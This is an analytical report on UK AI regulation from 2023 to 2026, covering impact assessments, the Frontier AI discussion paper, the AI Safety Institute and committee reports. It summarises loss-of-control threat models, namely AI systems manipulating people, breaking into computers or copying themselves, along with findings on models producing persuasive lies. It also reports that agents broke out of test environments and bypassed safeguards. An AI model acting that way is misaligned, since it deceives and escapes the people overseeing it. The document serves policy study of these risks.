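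- The benefits department uses a chatbot to advise claimants. AWO thought it very unlikely that a regulator would prevent harm, because enforcement would rest entirely with the Information Commissioner's Office.

Three cases cannot show how often harm would occur, but they suggest that "medium" averages very different levels of protection. The label looks fair for finance but generous for employment and benefits. Officials' one worked example of a harm, the £100 million for discrimination, was also in employment. A duty that adds no powers would not fix this uneven protection. The Ada Lovelace Institute still recommended the duty, but also asked the government to explore a common set of powers for regulators and increase their funding significantly.

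The government addressed some of these points in its February 2024 response. It announced £10 million to help regulators build AI expertise. That would cover about a year and a half of the extra spending on existing regulators that officials had modelled. The government also promised to review gaps in regulators' powers and remits, and asked some of them to publish their plans for AI by 30 April.

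The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology held its position on the main disagreement, arguing that legislating before government properly understood the risks would sacrifice some of AI's benefits and make it harder to adapt to new dangers. But it accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, and it set out a case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models. Officials had not appraised this narrow kind of law in 2023.

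The department also kept the principles non-statutory for the time being, saying this gave it "critical adaptability", and postponed a decision on the duty. In 2024 the UK therefore had voluntary principles with central functions added, a combination that was not among the four options.

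## Expert assessments and model tests from the 2023 summit onwards

Less than a month after publishing the white paper, the UK government put £100 million into foundation models, the technology that fitted the paper's framework least well. Ministers said in a press release of 24 April 2023, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, that a new Foundation Model Taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They talked mostly about growth and national capability, and cited research suggesting that broad adoption of these models could triple national productivity growth. They also discussed safety, mainly because businesses and the public would not adopt models they distrusted, an argument the white paper had also made.

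By October the emphasis had changed. Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, gave a speech at the Royal Society a week before hosting the first international AI Safety Summit. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, described the taskforce's £100 million as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most extreme and unlikely case humanity could lose control of it completely. He told people not to lose sleep over that last risk, which some experts thought would never happen, but argued that the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act.

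Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would test new models, but he did not propose a law, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He said that only the companies developing AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

The commitments made at the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, were all voluntary. Twenty-eight countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration. According to the chair's statement, which the UK government published, they reached an initial shared understanding of the risks from frontier AI and promised to build up the scientific evidence together. Several governments and leading companies also agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before and after release.

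### A different kind of evidence

The main document behind the speech was *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper. In it, officials reviewed what the most capable models could do and how they might cause harm. They drew on published research and, according to the government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, on intelligence assessments. Outside experts, including the Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio, commented on drafts, but the paper did not represent their views or government policy.

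Like the impact assessment, the discussion paper argues that developers have too little reason to prevent harm that falls on other people. The two documents otherwise have little in common. The impact assessment multiplies a number of firms by a cost, while the discussion paper describes what could follow from a model's capabilities.

Officials described two ways people could lose control of AI. In one, people hand over more and more decisions because AI is cheaper or better at them, until taking control back becomes too costly or risky. This could happen without anyone intending it. In the other, an AI system actively reduces human control, which requires both the disposition and the ability to do so. The disposition could come from a malicious user's instructions or from a goal that the system's developers never intended, since many goals are easier to achieve without human interference.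 The ability could come from manipulating people, breaking into computers, or copying itself across the internet.

Officials then looked for early signs of each ability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one view, and many moved towards that view. In simple deception games, larger models produced more persuasive lies than smaller ones. No system could yet keep itself running and copy itself without human help, though some could do parts of the task. Officials concluded that current abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk of this kind.

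This evidence makes the danger easier to understand, but it cannot replace the missing benefit figures. The discussion paper does not estimate the size of a possible loss or how much a law would reduce its probability. It cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2035 above 10%, but that is the chance that the capability will exist, and most of the argument about harm concerns what would happen afterwards.

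Officials also wrote that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks". That is reasonable in a document meant to prompt research, but it means the length of the list does not measure the overall danger.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | The size of the counted costs and benefits, if the assumptions hold | The value of preventing harms that officials did not price |
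| Expert judgement | Which dangers informed people find plausible, and by what route | A reliable probability, where experts disagree widely |
| Scenarios | How several trends might combine, so that planners can try out a policy against them | Which future is most likely |
| Tests of models | That a model can do something dangerous under test conditions | That a model is safe, or how much harm it would cause in use |

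The scenarios came from the Government Office for Science, whose report, published with the discussion paper, described several possible versions of 2030. Public Sector Executive reported that the scenarios report also covered the main uncertainties in frontier AI development.

Model tests are the only evidence in the table that comes from observing the systems themselves. A test can show that a model is able to give working help with a cyberattack, but a failed attempt does not show that it is unable to, because the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Users often discover abilities that testers missed, and developers can add new ones after release through better prompts, extra tools or further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology accepted this when it described the new institute's work. It said the institute could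 give early warning of dangerous abilities but would not declare any system "safe", because it was not clear that any available technique could justify that.

Some studies had found that models could give instructions for obtaining biological and chemical materials, but officials noted that none had yet checked how much this added to what a user could find through an ordinary web search. Without that comparison, testers can learn what a model knows but can't tell how much more dangerous it makes someone.

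### Where the experts disagreed

The discussion paper reports disagreement on nearly every question. Several leading companies thought that within the decade they might build AI that outperforms human experts at most economically valuable work. Many other researchers, perhaps most, did not expect AI to match general human abilities within twenty years. Experts disagreed about whether models reasoned or relied on memory and simple rules of thumb, and about how much AI would add to the risk of biological attack.

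Experts disagreed most about loss of control. Many thought it very unlikely, and some complained that it distracted from harms already happening. Many others thought it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. Officials concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood", without trying to settle the disagreement.

That conclusion is easier to defend for research than for regulation. A testing programme can be worth funding even if the danger turns out to be small, because finding that out is useful. A costly law needs a stronger case than this sort of disagreement provides, but the disagreement doesn't justify valuing the risk at zero either.

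### Whether the two positions conflict

Sunak's position, like the white paper's, was that the government should learn more about AI before legislating. The white paper had already given central government the job of monitoring severe but improbable risks, and Sunak's institute could be seen as an expansion of that work.

Sunak's speech gave unlikely risks more weight than the impact assessment did. Officials had planned to spend £5.8 million a year on central functions for the whole economy. The taskforce's initial £100 million would have paid for about seventeen years of that, though it also covered infrastructure and procurement. Sunak justified the spending by arguing that a very bad outcome deserves attention even when it is improbable. By the same reasoning, the impact assessment would have needed at least a rough range for the value of avoiding a catastrophe. The speech therefore weakened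 the analysis behind the policy on legislation, though it did not change the policy itself.

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute objected to the premise they shared. Quoted in Oxford Sparks' *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), he called the claim that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years studying how it works and how to reduce its main social and ethical risks. His objection is strong for harms that regulators have long experience of, such as discrimination in hiring, but weaker for frontier models, because their developers could not predict which abilities the next model would have.

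In August 2023, before the summit, the Commons technology committee had also recommended a "tightly focused" AI bill, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The committee warned that if the government left the bill out of that November's King's Speech, the coming election would delay any such law until the end of 2025. No such law had passed by then.

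Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023) made a rather different criticism in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, published in *Internet Policy Review* in May, well before the speech. They liked the idea of leaving AI to sector regulators, who understand the context in which people use it, but doubted that it would work while central government was weakening checks to promote innovation. They thought the danger was greatest for general-purpose AI that affects many sectors at once. The proposed central functions sounded promising, but the white paper gave little detail about their resources.

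Roberts and colleagues also raised a constitutional difficulty that the impact assessment's cost comparison omits. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland control some policy areas in which people use AI, such as health and education. A law covering all AI would have to rest on powers that Westminster keeps, such as data protection, or win the consent of the devolved governments. Otherwise, Westminster would have to break the convention that it does not normally legislate on devolved matters without consent. This difficulty gives some support to the sector-led approach. But Roberts and colleagues proposed giving sector regulators more power, capacity and coordination, which a testing institute does not do.

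### The conditions for binding rules

In its February 2024 response to the consultation, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept existing regulators primarily responsible for regulating AI, supported by the £10 million for AI expertise. It went further than the white paper on foundation models, repeating that general-purpose systems fit no single regulator's remit and adding that this could leave some risks without effective safeguards.

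The department illustrated the problem with an invented case. An accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a UK supplier, which built it on a foreign company's foundation model. The model learned from biased employment data, so the tool rejects a well-qualified applicant. Equality law can usually be applied only to the accountancy firm, which is least able to find or fix the fault. In 2023 the department had worried about giving developers too much responsibility, but it now thought new duties on them might work better.

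It suggested applying them only to the few companies above a threshold, based on the computing power used in training and on tests of dangerous abilities. Duties might cover transparency, risk management and corporate governance. But the government would consider legislating only if:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate
- it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks
- it was not confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively
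- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks
- it was confident that mandatory measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly dampening innovation and competition

These conditions put the burden of proof on those who argue for acting. The last is a qualitative cost-benefit test that does not specify how much risk reduction would justify a given loss of innovation. The second and fifth require evidence that a measure works, which may be hard to get while the measure is voluntary and companies can choose how much to disclose.

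In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee supported the overall approach but found that the government had "recently pivoted too far" towards high-stakes safety, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK regulation of AI and large language models* (2024).

Voluntary testing had problems within months. Sunak had said that companies trusted the UK with privileged access to their models. But according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons technology committee found in a 2024 report that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release. The MPs asked the next government to name any company that had refused. This is directly relevant to the third condition, because under a voluntary scheme a government can do little about a refusal except publicise it.

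### Labour's bill and the evidence of 2026

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto commitment on the safe development and use of frontier models. It then promised a bill but put off consulting on it. A witness said in evidence published by UK Parliament that the consultation had reportedly been delayed again, until the following year. Ministers had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", which the witness thought too narrow to cover systems like ChatGPT.

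The bill had still not appeared by the summer of 2026. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a peer pointed out that ministers were legislating across sectors on cybersecurity but had hesitated to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

Two parliamentary committees then asked for quite different legislation. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), with bans on the most dangerous uses, risk-based rules for others, strong sanctions and a new regulator. The committee was worried about discrimination, privacy and people's inability to get redress. Its proposal is close to the central-regulator option that officials rejected in 2023. The government missed its deadline to reply and made no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human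 Rights*.

In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) focused on frontier AI. The committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and listed ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power to demand access to models, a duty to report incidents and a power to halt a deployment. It praised the institute, by then called the AI Security Institute, but noted that voluntary cooperation did not guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagreed about safety.

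The evidence had also changed since 2023. The discussion paper had described AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, as prone to getting stuck in loops. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee later reported that agents had broken out of test environments, bypassed safeguards and accessed government systems. These observed events are firmer evidence than a scenario, though the summary gives no cost for the damage.

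*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter that the institute's leaders sent to Andy Burnham, the Prime Minister, on 29 November. They said they knew of no method that ensures a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. They also described how far companies had gone in using AI to develop AI. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding their shares.

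The letter strengthens the case that existing safeguards are inadequate, which is the first of the 2024 conditions. It also makes the fifth condition harder to meet, because a law cannot require a technique that nobody has. But rules on access, incident reporting and independent checks don't depend on such a technique, and several of the committee's ten gaps are of this kind.

Burnham responded the next day with a diplomatic plan. He wants the UK to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check developers' work, and the public is confident that AI is a force for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will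 chair. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

Burnham's statement calls for urgent international agreement on these four points and does not mention a UK AI bill. A practical argument for starting abroad is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, and UK law has limited reach over them. But international agreement depends on other governments. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that President Trump told the United Nations in September he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global standards at the same meeting.

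Ministers have been more willing to legislate on cybersecurity. Burnham promised to pass a bill that would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. He cited a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though the investigation was still under way.

### The duty and the missing figures

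The duty on regulators has probably never come into force. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology left it on hold in 2024 while it reviewed regulators' plans and powers. In 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights described the legal landscape as "patchy and confused". It also found that no single body co-ordinates AI regulation, more than two years after the department said it had set up a central function to make the approach coherent.

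It is unclear whether officials completed a final-stage impact assessment. In 2024 the government had still not decided whether to introduce the duty. It is also unclear whether they carried out the review promised within about three years, which was due around 2026. In 2024 the department was still planning to consult on how to measure whether the framework worked.

The department made its 2024 case for frontier rules without estimating what they would cost developers or how much harm they would prevent. The human rights committee's proposals resemble rules that officials once costed at £7.6 billion, using a 2021 EU draft. The impact assessment has no figure for the narrower law that the business committee has in mind.
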